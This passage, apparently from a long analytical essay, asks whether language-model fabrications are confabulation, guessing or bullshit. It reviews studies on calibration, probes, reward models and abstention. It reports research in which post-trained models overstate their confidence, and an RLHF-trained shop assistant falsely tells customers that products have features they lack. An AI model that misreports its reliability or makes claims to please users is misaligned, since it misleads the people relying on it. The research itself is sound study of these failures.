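| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

Confabulations fell by 73% in the treated group. The effect was 2.85 standard deviations, and researchers usually consider 0.8 large. Five of the waiting patients later had the treatment, and their average fell to 11.0. Relatives reported fewer arguments and less need for supervision at home.

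The patients' correct answers rose by almost as much as their confabulations fell, and they didn't leave more questions unanswered, so greater caution alone can't explain the improvement. They must therefore have been able to retrieve many of the memories they needed. Triviño and colleagues think that the treatment corrected a problem early in retrieval, perhaps in how patients selected relevant information, and that their slower, conscious checking was still intact. But the sessions trained patients both to pay attention while learning and to check their answers, so we can't tell from the trial which helped. Better attention alone could have produced more correct answers.

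The size of the effect needs to be replicated under stricter conditions. The researchers did not assign patients at random. They first alternated between the groups, then put patients from the city in the waiting group and those from elsewhere in the treatment group, because some waiting patients had left hospital before their turn came. The therapist knew which group each patient was in. The waiting patients had no comparable sessions, so practice or the therapist's attention might explain part of the difference. The researchers registered the trial only after seeing the results. They report that the benefit lasted beyond 18 months, but only one patient took the tests that late.

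### A broader use of the word

Philosophers and psychologists also use "confabulation" for false explanations from people whose memory is normal. The best-known examples come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In most people the left half controls speech. In an experiment in the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of one such patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half. When he was asked to choose matching pictures, his right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half had not seen the snow or chosen the shovel, but he gave the explanation without hesitation.

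Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also confabulated in this sense when they explained their choice of stockings, but how broadly the term should apply is disputed. Under the philosopher William Hirstein's definition, a person confabulates only if they should have known that their claim was badly founded. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* objects that this would exclude the shoppers, who could not discover by introspection what had influenced their choice.

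## Whether fabrication by a language model is confabulation

Many people call a language model's fabrications confabulation because a model citing a nonexistent paper can sound as sure as a patient describing a visit that never happened. The term implies that the process that should detect weak answers has failed. If that process has detected a weak answer and the model gives it anyway, the model is guessing. Developers would correct guessing by changing how the model uses its confidence signal, and confabulation by improving the signal itself.

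### Hirstein's definition

Hirstein, in *What is confabulation?*, proposes that a person confabulates if and only if six conditions hold:

1. The person makes a claim.
2. They believe it.
3. The belief is ill-grounded.
4. They do not know that it is ill-grounded.
5. They should know that it is.
6. They are confident.

The belief condition excludes lies and jokes. A confabulation doesn't have to be false. Hirstein gives the example of a Korsakoff patient who names the wrong day four times and then names the right one. We may still want to call the fifth answer a confabulation, because the patient had no better basis for it than for the others. Similarly, a model that makes up a footballer's birthplace has fabricated it even if the guess is right.

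Hirstein thinks confabulation requires two failures. The person loses a source of knowledge, such as memory or sight, and the processes that check their claims also fail. Someone with only the first problem would notice the loss and admit it. In a language model, the first problem corresponds to an ordinary gap in knowledge, and the second to a failure of monitoring.

A chat assistant's invented answer easily meets the conditions about claiming, grounding and confidence, if we judge confidence by its wording. The other three conditions are harder to apply. We could say that a model "believes" a claim if an internal state leads it to treat the claim as true in what it writes next. This is a thin sense of belief, but researchers can test for it.

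Finding a sign of ignorance in a model's activations doesn't settle whether the model knows that its claim is ill-grounded. Hirstein describes split-brain patients who hold a key in the left hand with their eyes closed. The right half of the brain identifies the key, but the left half, which controls speech, confidently calls it a pen or a lighter. Hirstein counts this as confabulation even though the correct information is elsewhere in the same brain. A probe might likewise find information that has no effect on what the model writes.

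The most difficult condition is that the person should know the claim is ill-grounded. Hirstein takes this to mean that someone whose brain was working properly would not make the claim. Models have no equivalent of the healthy people who set that standard for patients. *Faultless ignorance* (2009) argues that definitions like Hirstein's do not give sufficient conditions for confabulation. One of its authors explains in *Confabulatory explanations*, on The Brains Blog, that their comments on Hirstein rely on the principle that "ought" implies "can". On that principle, a model should know that its claim is ill-grounded only if its activations, or its answers to other questions, could have revealed the problem.

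### Text prediction and invented references

"Confabulation" is a poor description of what a base model does. When a base model completes a sentence about the fictitious Michael Batkin by naming a sport, it has no basis for its choice, but it is continuing a text that might be a novel, and its training doesn't require it to withhold unsupported statements. The model may already have the relevant information, since Ferrando and colleagues found features for unknown names in the base version of Gemma 2. But only post-training gives it the task of using that information.

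Chat assistants do have that job, and they are known to invent references. In 2023, Hussam Alkaissi and Samy McFarlane asked ChatGPT for evidence to support its claims about biology. It gave five references to papers that did not exist, with identification numbers that belonged to unrelated papers.

An invented reference for an obscure author could arise in at least three ways. The author's name might be just familiar enough to suppress a refusal, as Karpathy's name seems to have done in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The monitor would then have given the wrong result, which fits Hirstein's account. Or the model might have no information that could distinguish a real title from an invented one. It would then not be at fault for its ignorance, so it would not meet the condition that it should know. Finally, the model might detect that the name is unfamiliar but answer anyway. Three of the models that Brzezinka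 tested had activations that separated real athletes from invented ones, but they never declined to answer. Answering despite such a signal looks more like guessing than confabulation, unless the signal is cut off from the model's output, as in the split-brain patients.

The reference would look the same in all three cases, so the wording can't show whether it is a confabulation.

### Certain errors on questions the model can answer

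A model can also be certain of a wrong answer to a question it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in versions of Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked each question again after one of two introductions. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. The other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students taking a hard test on which guessing is better than leaving an answer blank.

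The introductions caused errors on roughly 2% to 20% of the questions in the final data, depending on the model and setting. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy and the probability of the answer's first token. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Certainty was above the threshold for between 10% and 40% of the errors. For the Mistral base model with the child's introduction, this was about 20% of 691 errors, or roughly 0.7% of the 19,607 answers in that test.

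Some of these "errors" were defensible. When asked what measures the number of different species in an area, one model changed its answer from "biodiversity" to "species richness", which is the more precise term. Another changed its answer about who played the mother in *Lost in Space* from June Lockhart, of the original series, to Molly Parker, of the remake. A model is likely to be confident in answers like these, so marking them wrong would inflate the share of errors made with certainty.

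The certain errors recurred on the same questions under the two introductions more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing the number of questions that produced certain errors under both introductions by the number that did so under either. For Mistral's base model on one dataset, the overlap was 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors. But the overlap for its least certain errors was 23%, so certainty made little difference. In the instruction-tuned version, the overlap was 36% for the most certain errors and 14% for the least certain, which is better evidence that confident errors are a distinct group.

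Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would not call these errors confabulations. They use that word only when a model gives a confident wrong answer under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting tested. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

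Kim and colleagues' test is useful because it separates facts a model can retrieve from facts it apparently can't. In their experiments, about ten rewordings were enough to give fairly stable labels. But the clinical evidence doesn't support limiting "confabulation" to missing or inaccessible knowledge. Triviño and colleagues' results suggest that confabulating patients can still have many of the memories they need. Farquhar and colleagues instead use the word for errors that change from one attempt to the next.

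### What a model treats as true while answering

Repeated answers and high token probabilities don't show whether a model has detected its error. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, examined this more directly in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton". The researchers kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked separate questions, such as where Clinton was born. They then let the model continue writing after its answer to see whether it would retract the answer.

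The models seldom retracted their wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of them on questions of this kind, and the other two models retracted 11% and 13%. On questions about the children of little-known parents, the rates ranged from 1.5% to 15%.

Yang and Jia considered two explanations. The models might have registered the errors but not mentioned them, or they might have treated the wrong answers as true. The researchers trained probes on the models' activations for right and wrong answers to unrelated questions, then applied them to the models' own answers. The probes were poor at separating right from wrong but much better at predicting which answers a model would retract. When the researchers pushed the activations in the "incorrect" direction at the end of the answer, the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, including right ones. Pushing them the other way almost eliminated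 retractions.

These are the best examples of confabulation in Hirstein's sense. The model treats an ill-grounded claim as true, although it has the knowledge that would expose the mistake. Calling what the probe measures "belief" is still an interpretation, and another probe might have detected a sign of the error that this one missed. Tan and colleagues' probes detected consistent errors well above chance. The questions also make the error unusually easy to miss, because each answer is a real person who meets part of the description. An invented reference may arise differently.

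### When a model admits that it guessed

If a user asks "Did you guess that?" and the model says yes, its answer does not settle whether it guessed. The admission is new text, produced after the model reads the question. The question may suggest that the earlier answer was wrong, and post-training may have taught the model to apologise when challenged. A model can also describe its own processing incorrectly, as Claude did when it gave a false account of how it adds.

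A better test would be to ask the model the same neutral question after right and wrong answers. If it is equally likely to say it guessed in both cases, the admission is only a habit of wording. If it says so mainly after wrong answers, it has useful information about its reliability, but it may have got that information by checking the answer afterwards. Neither result would show that the information was available when the model answered.

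Afendulev and colleagues' method of copying the state stored during an answer could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could copy that state between confident and doubtful runs that gave the same answer. If the later admission changed with the copied state, information from the time of answering would be affecting the admission.

### The guessing account

In March 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued for calling these errors guesses in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*. He compares a model to a student who knows nothing about the cotton gin but writes an essay on it anyway, inventing a historian, because even a tiny chance of being right is better than a blank page. Alexander says most students would be too embarrassed to do this, while a model has no shame. He argues that training rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones, so a model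 learns to always guess, and that companies then use post-training to make it guess less.

This explains why ignorance alone doesn't stop a model from answering, but it misdescribes the first stage of training. As a commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out, a model in that stage assigns probabilities to possible next tokens rather than choosing one, and the penalty depends on how little probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that puts 1% on "Smith" after "my friend Mr." may represent its uncertainty very well. Guessing starts later, when the software has to pick a word. Alexander's description better fits tests that score a blank and a wrong answer equally, an incentive that can also affect post-training.

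Alexander also claims that a model "knows" it is guessing, because features related to deception are active while it fabricates. His original title was "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends persuaded him that a model with no better answer isn't lying. The evidence from lie detectors is hard to interpret. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) studied models told to lie, for instance about the capital of Australia. Such a model may have the right answer available, unlike one that invents a reference. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that earlier tests often confused lack of knowledge with deception, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive.

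Even a reliable difference in activations would not prove that the model knows it is fabricating. Another commenter cited two brain-imaging studies in which activity differed between true and false memories, although people judged both to be real. Those people were unaware of the error despite the signal in their brains, so a model could have a similar signal and still be confabulating.

### Other names for the error

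The other common names for fabrication also imply something about how it arises. The predictions in the table are stricter than some people who use each name would accept, but they make the differences between these accounts testable.

| Description | What goes on during a fabrication | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model misreads its input | Errors should involve text in the prompt |
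| Bullshit | Truth has no influence on the answer | Changing an internal signal of truth should not change the reply |
| Role-play | The model writes what a character would say | Changing the character should change the errors |
| Guessing | The model registers weak support and answers anyway | A penalty for errors should remove mainly wrong answers |
| Confabulation | The model fails to register weak support | A penalty should remove right and wrong answers about equally |

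"Hallucination" is the least accurate term taken literally, because a person who hallucinates seems to perceive something that isn't there. A model can misread a document, but it can also invent a paper when it has no document to read. Researchers still use the word, mainly as a general label, but not consistently. Kim and colleagues found that only 35% of the papers they reviewed defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. In a survey they cite, about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication", which describes the output without explaining it.

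The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech that is indifferent to truth. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he says that liars misrepresent the facts or their own beliefs, while bullshitters misrepresent what they are up to. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They argue that ChatGPT's output is soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, it aims to produce convincing text, which need not be true.

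This argument applies equally to ChatGPT's correct answers, as its supporters accept, so it can't explain why a model fabricates on one question and not on another. It also depends on what the model was built to do, but training may have produced processes that respond to truth. Yang and Jia changed whether models retracted an answer by altering an internal signal related to correctness, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to truth. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues more moderately that models bullshit when they answer factual questions without first assessing whether the content is true, but that with suitable safeguards they need not. "Bullshit" is therefore a better description of a model that answers every question than of one that declines when a name is unfamiliar.

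Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that we think of a chat assistant as playing a character. This fits some results well, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to give a square root while playing a preschool student. Simhi and colleagues' story about Alice and Bob may also have led models to answer as Bob, the weaker student, who only needs to pass. If so, those errors would be weak evidence of what the model treats as true. But role-play doesn't exclude the other explanations. A model playing a knowledgeable assistant still has to determine what it knows, and it can fail to do that or fail to use the result.

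Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, made an early case for that word by focusing on storytelling. They argued that models, like people, make sense of incomplete information by turning it into a coherent narrative, and that this tendency could be valuable. A classifier trained to recognise stories gave higher average scores to fabricated replies than to truthful ones in three collections of dialogue:

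| Collection | Fabricated replies | Truthful replies |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The evidence is weak. People wrote the FaithDial replies, and BEGIN mixes human replies with those of old models such as GPT-2. The gap was smallest in HaluEval, where the fabrications came from ChatGPT. More story-like replies also scored higher for coherence, but story-likeness explained almost none of the variation in coherence (a pseudo-R² of 0.004, where 0 means no explanatory value).

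Sui and colleagues' definition also relies on the idea that people confabulate to fill gaps, which Schnider's experiments only partly support. The three models that never declined to answer Brzezinka's questions about invented athletes fit that idea better than most of Schnider's patients did.

### Deciding between guessing and confabulation

The Hillary Clinton errors are the clearest confabulations, and the Karpathy answer probably belongs with them because the model's familiarity features gave the wrong result. The models that answered questions about every invented athlete were more likely guessing. It is unclear how to classify the errors that Simhi and colleagues reported, because a model's certainty about the next token doesn't show whether another part of it detected a problem.

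Changing the penalty for a wrong answer would help to decide such cases. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about obscure authors and gets 40 right. Researchers then tell it that a wrong answer will lose points but a blank will not, and it leaves 50 questions blank. If it had answered 45 of those wrongly before, the model had information about its reliability and had not been using it. If it had answered only 30 of them wrongly, it chose its blanks no better than at random, since 60% of its original answers were wrong.

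Random blanks would not prove that monitoring had failed, because the model might have a working signal that the instruction did not connect to its decision to answer. Researchers would also need to probe the activations before each answer and then change what the probe detects. If they found a signal that distinguished real references from invented ones, and strengthening it made the model abstain, that would be evidence for guessing. Confabulation would be the better explanation if repeated searches found no such signal, even though the model could recognise the invented references as false when asked separately.

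## Whether training for helpfulness weakens monitoring

Whether a model is guessing or confabulating depends on its information about its own reliability, and post-training may change that information or how the model uses it. Developers train assistants to produce responses that people rate highly. If confident answers get higher ratings than admissions of ignorance, this training could make fabrication more common in at least three ways.

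| Hypothesis | What training changes | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost signal | The activations carry less information about whether an answer will be right | Compare the AUROC of probes trained separately on each version of the model |
| Misreporting | The activations keep this information, but the confidence the model expresses reflects it less well | Compare the calibration and sensitivity of expressed confidence with those of a probe |
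| Lower threshold | The model answers at levels of confidence where it used to abstain | Compare how often it answers at each level of a probe's score |

Suppose a probe separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80 before training. If no probe can do better than 0.60 afterward, the model has lost part of the signal. If a probe still reaches 0.80 but the model reports 95% confidence in every answer, its reports don't reflect the signal it still has. If the model used to abstain when its chance of being right was below 50% and now abstains only below 10%, its threshold for answering has dropped. Training could cause all three changes at once.

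Researchers need a new probe for each version of the model because training may move the information to a different direction in the activations. They also have to account for changes in skill, since AUROC tends to rise with skill. Most before-and-after studies measure how well the confidence in a model's output matches its accuracy, rather than using probes. That measurement can't distinguish a lost signal from one the model misreports.

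### Early comparisons

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included an early comparison of the model before and after reinforcement learning, using multiple-choice questions. Before the training, the probability GPT-4 gave to an option closely matched how often that option was right, but the match was clearly worse afterward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint the charts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, reports on later models have not included this comparison. Outsiders can't make it themselves unless the developer releases the base model, so most later evidence comes from open-weight models.

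Kadavath and colleagues found a similar distortion in a model trained with RLHF, but largely corrected it by raising the temperature to 2.5. A higher temperature flattens a model's probabilities. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, if a model gave 95% to one of four options and split the rest equally, a temperature of 2.5 would reduce that option's probability to 63%.

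The same temperature worked for three sets of questions. A single number can't add information about which answers are right, so the model's probabilities probably still contained much of that information in an exaggerated form. Misreporting is therefore a better explanation for this model than a lost signal. However, Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature change can't fix.

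Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested versions of Meta's LLaMA 7B on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and multiple-choice questions. They found that instruction tuning, which comes before RLHF in post-training, made the token probabilities less well calibrated, especially when another language model had written the example responses. RLHF made calibration little worse.

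### Six models before and after post-training

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It tests the post-trained versions with both plain text and the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The table gives the expected calibration error of the token probabilities.

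| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

With plain-text prompts, post-training raised average accuracy from 68% to 72% but tripled the average calibration error. Adding the chat format raised accuracy by about one more percentage point and calibration error slightly, so most of the increase in calibration error came from the training.

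Asking the models for their confidence gave similar results, whether the method was P(True), a percentage, or a choice of phrases from "very low" to "very high". Across the six models and three methods, the post-trained version in its chat format was worse calibrated than the base version in all 18 comparisons. For Gemma 3 4B, the error of P(True) rose from 0.02 to 0.65. But the base models were already poor at stating percentages, with errors from 0.17 to 0.52.

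The released assistants had been through several kinds of training, so this comparison can't show which kind worsened their calibration. It also can't show whether the models lost information, because calibration error does not measure sensitivity.

Liu and colleagues describe a comparison by Cacioli that did measure sensitivity and found almost the same d′ and meta-d′ in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3. This would be evidence against the signal being lost in tuning. However, the comparison seems to rely on the method for open questions that Cacioli has since withdrawn, and Liu and colleagues consider the effect of post-training on metacognition not yet well established. Ferrando and colleagues provide better evidence that at least part of the signal survives, because the features they found in base versions of Gemma 2 also control refusals in the chat versions. A direct test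 would be to train probes for correctness before and after each stage of post-training, using the same questions.

### Reward models that prefer confidence

RLHF could encourage overconfidence through the reward model, the second model that learns to predict people's preferences. Developers train it to score responses so that

probability that response A is preferred to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

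where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then makes the assistant more likely to produce high-scoring responses, whatever the reason for the high scores.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models give a response a higher score when it states high confidence. They took responses from a standard test of reward models and made two copies of each, one ending with a random confidence rating from 7 to 10 and the other with one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even for responses that the test classed as the worse of a pair. When the worse response had the high rating and the better one had the low rating, the reward models scored the worse response above the better one much more often than they did without the ratings.

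Leng and colleagues point out that the data for training reward models generally lack stated confidence scores. A reward model therefore has little chance to learn that high confidence is good only when the answer is right. If adding "Confidence: 9" raises the score of any answer, an assistant can earn more reward by always adding it.

Two instruction-tuned models gave varied ratings of their confidence in their answers to common-sense questions, but versions trained further on preferences gave mostly high ratings. In tests on six datasets, reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model generally improved accuracy, but it also raised calibration error and lowered AUROC, which here measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

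The lower AUROC does not prove that the models lost information about their reliability. Suppose a model used to rate its right answers 9 and its wrong answers 6, and now rates them all 9. The AUROC of its ratings would fall from 1 to 0.5 even if its activations still separated the two groups perfectly. Leng and colleagues' results show that the models' reports got worse, but only a probe could show whether the underlying information also got worse.

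Zhu and colleagues may have found less harm from RLHF because they measured token probabilities, whereas Leng and colleagues measured the confidence scores that models wrote. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites several other studies in which post-training changed stated confidence even as models improved at their tasks. But RLHF also affected token probabilities in GPT-4 and in Kadavath and colleagues' model, so the details of the training must also matter.

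### Greater confidence in one's own answers

A model's stated confidence also depends on whose answer it appears to be judging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answers both in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written them, and in the user's turn. The table shows how much more confident models were in answers that appeared to be their own.

| Method | Average of six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
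|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 points | 8 points |
| Percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Phrase | 27 points | 22 points |

Only one of the four options was right, so a model's confidence in them should have added up to 100%. When the answers appeared to come from the user, the average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the method. When they appeared to be the model's own, it was between 198% and 315%. Models were also more confident in answers to math word problems and open questions when those answers appeared to be their own.

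An assistant that merely tended to agree with its user would be more confident in an answer when it appeared in the user's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models are more confident in answers in their own turn because they would not normally give an answer they had low confidence in. But the researchers inserted these answers themselves, and they tried every option, including ones the model would not have chosen.

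The question and the answer were the same in both cases, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference. This is a clear example of misreporting, although part of the gap may come from a slight difference in the instructions, which asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. The comparison didn't include base models, so it doesn't show that post-training created the bias.

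### Training an assistant to please shoppers

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained with RLHF to maximise a user's immediate satisfaction. The models acted as assistants in a simulated shop, where a customer wanted a particular feature, such as 5G support. The researchers controlled whether the assistant's product data listed the feature as present, as absent or not at all. The table shows how Llama 3 8B described the feature before and after RLHF.

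| Product data | Claimed it was present: before | After | Expressed uncertainty: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Left out | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

Before RLHF, the model usually expressed uncertainty when the data had no information about a product feature. After RLHF, it usually claimed that the product had the feature. It also made this claim in about two-thirds of the cases where the data showed that the product didn't have it, so missing information can't explain all of the model's false claims.

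Liang and colleagues argue that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, without becoming much more confused about what was true. To estimate its beliefs, they asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probabilities of its answers. They then measured how closely its claims followed these beliefs, using what they call the Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |r|, where r = ((m₁ − m₀) / s) × √(q(1 − q))

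Here m₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, m₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, s is the standard deviation of its beliefs, q is the share of statements it claims are true, and r is the correlation between its beliefs and claims. The index is 0 when the claims follow the beliefs perfectly or reverse them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would, and 1 when the two have no linear relationship. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355.

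Liang and colleagues interpret a higher index as greater indifference to truth, but the index can also rise because the model has a lower threshold for claiming that something is true. Suppose a model gives ten statements probabilities of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. If it claims that only the five above 50% are true, the index is 0.13. If it claims that all nine above 10% are true, the index rises to 0.48, although its claims still depend entirely on its beliefs. This increase is larger than the one Liang and colleagues measured. Their results are good evidence that the model's claims changed more than its beliefs, but they don't show whether it disregarded its beliefs or just needed less support to make a claim.

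The models were small, and the training rewarded them for satisfying customers who couldn't yet know whether the advice was right. The effects were also much weaker outside the simulated shop. Claims without evidence became 55.6% more frequent in the shop, compared with 9.4% in a broader set of advice scenarios and 4.2% on political questions. Commercial post-training often aims to reduce fabrication as well as to please users, so although this experiment shows what a badly chosen reward can do, it doesn't show that typical assistants have changed in the same way.

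### When guessing earns a better score

Even without a preference for confident wording, a scoring rule can make abstention costly. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam in which a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a blank earn nothing. If p is the chance that an answer is right and c is the number of points lost for an error, the expected score for answering is

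p − c(1 − p)

A correct answer scores 1 point, and "I don't know" scores 0. With no penalty for wrong answers, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average. With a 3-point penalty, the same guess loses 1.8 points on average.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 | Error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
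| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in each question's instructions, so that a model can answer or abstain accordingly.

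"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a helpful response containing fabrications. A developer who chooses among versions of a model by these scores will therefore tend to favour those that guess.

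When wrong answers carry no penalty, a model gains nothing by using its confidence to decide whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues' argument therefore predicts that models will answer at lower confidence, but not that they will lose the confidence signal itself. Their argument is about which behaviour scores highest, and they did not train models under different scoring rules to test it. Developers can also reward abstention directly, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's default of declining to answer suggests that some have.

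Scoring and helpfulness training can't be the original cause of fabrication either, because base models fabricate too. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a well-calibrated base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many never appear at all, and the model can only guess those.

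Good calibration doesn't prevent these errors. A base model with no information about someone's birthday could give each of the 365 dates the same probability. It would be perfectly calibrated, but any date it produced would almost certainly be wrong. It could avoid the error only by abstaining, which assistants don't always do even when instructed to. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

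### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training might also teach models to fabricate. If the example responses contain facts a model doesn't know, it could learn to make statements that its own knowledge doesn't support. Gekhman and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 by fine-tuning a Google model on different proportions of new facts, and found that more new facts led to more wrong answers.

In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) repeated the experiment with three base models. They first tested which facts each model knew, then fine-tuned it on seven question sets of equal size, ranging from entirely known to entirely unknown facts. The table shows accuracy on separate questions.

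| Model | Trained on known facts | Trained on unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% |

The training on unknown facts made it harder for the models to retrieve facts they already had. By steering a single feature, the researchers raised the Llama model's accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%. Across the three models, the version trained on known facts also got 72% to 87% of the answers recovered this way right. Training had evidently blocked access to some facts without erasing them. But the recovery was partial, and many of the recovered facts were about countries and capitals.

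This experiment provides little evidence about monitoring because the models weren't trained to abstain and the researchers counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. The models may have become worse at detecting their ignorance, or they may have detected it just as well but hadn't learned to admit it. Dimakopoulos and colleagues also cite a finding by Kang and colleagues that models respond to unfamiliar questions the way their training examples did. If those examples always gave a definite answer, the model would learn to do the same.

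### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured abstention more directly, using over 35,000 unanswerable questions. They include questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out essential details. For example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The main score is the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Asking for clarification or pointing out the problem counts as abstaining.

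To compare stages of training, the researchers tested Tülu 3, whose developers released models from successive stages of post-training. Instruction tuning and preference training mostly increased abstention compared with the base model, but abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during instruction tuning. Abstention also fell in the final stage, which used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program could check, mostly in mathematics and instruction-following.

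In these results, training for helpfulness did not always make models less willing to admit ignorance. Preference training may make an assistant sound more confident while also teaching it to recognise some questions it shouldn't answer. The final stage lowered abstention by rewarding correct answers rather than pleasing ones, as we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument if abstaining earned no reward.

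Training models to reason had a similar effect. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on questions about mathematics and science, which reasoning training emphasises. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate, but it abstained equally often or less. When a question lacked necessary details, the models often invented them and then answered.

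The reasoning text contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers. This could mean that the models detected the problem but didn't act on it, in which case training had weakened control rather than monitoring. But counting doubts in the reasoning text as abstentions also produced more false alarms on questions that did have answers. This was particularly true for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Some of the doubts may therefore have been a learned writing style rather than a sign that the model had detected a problem.

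*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to abstain when it can't. This suggests that reasoning training does not remove the signal entirely, but it does not show whether the training weakens it.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning can also reduce sensitivity. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning made it harder for models to judge their own answers. Training small models on a larger model's reasoning had a similar effect. The study tested models only on manipulating digits, so the result may not apply to factual questions.

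Abstention rates depend heavily on the question. Among the 20 models Kirichenko and colleagues tested, scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on one set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average score. These models are now old, but Cacioli's 2026 tests also found large differences in how often models withdrew their answers. No single figure describes how often current assistants fabricate or abstain.

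### The comparison with motive in people

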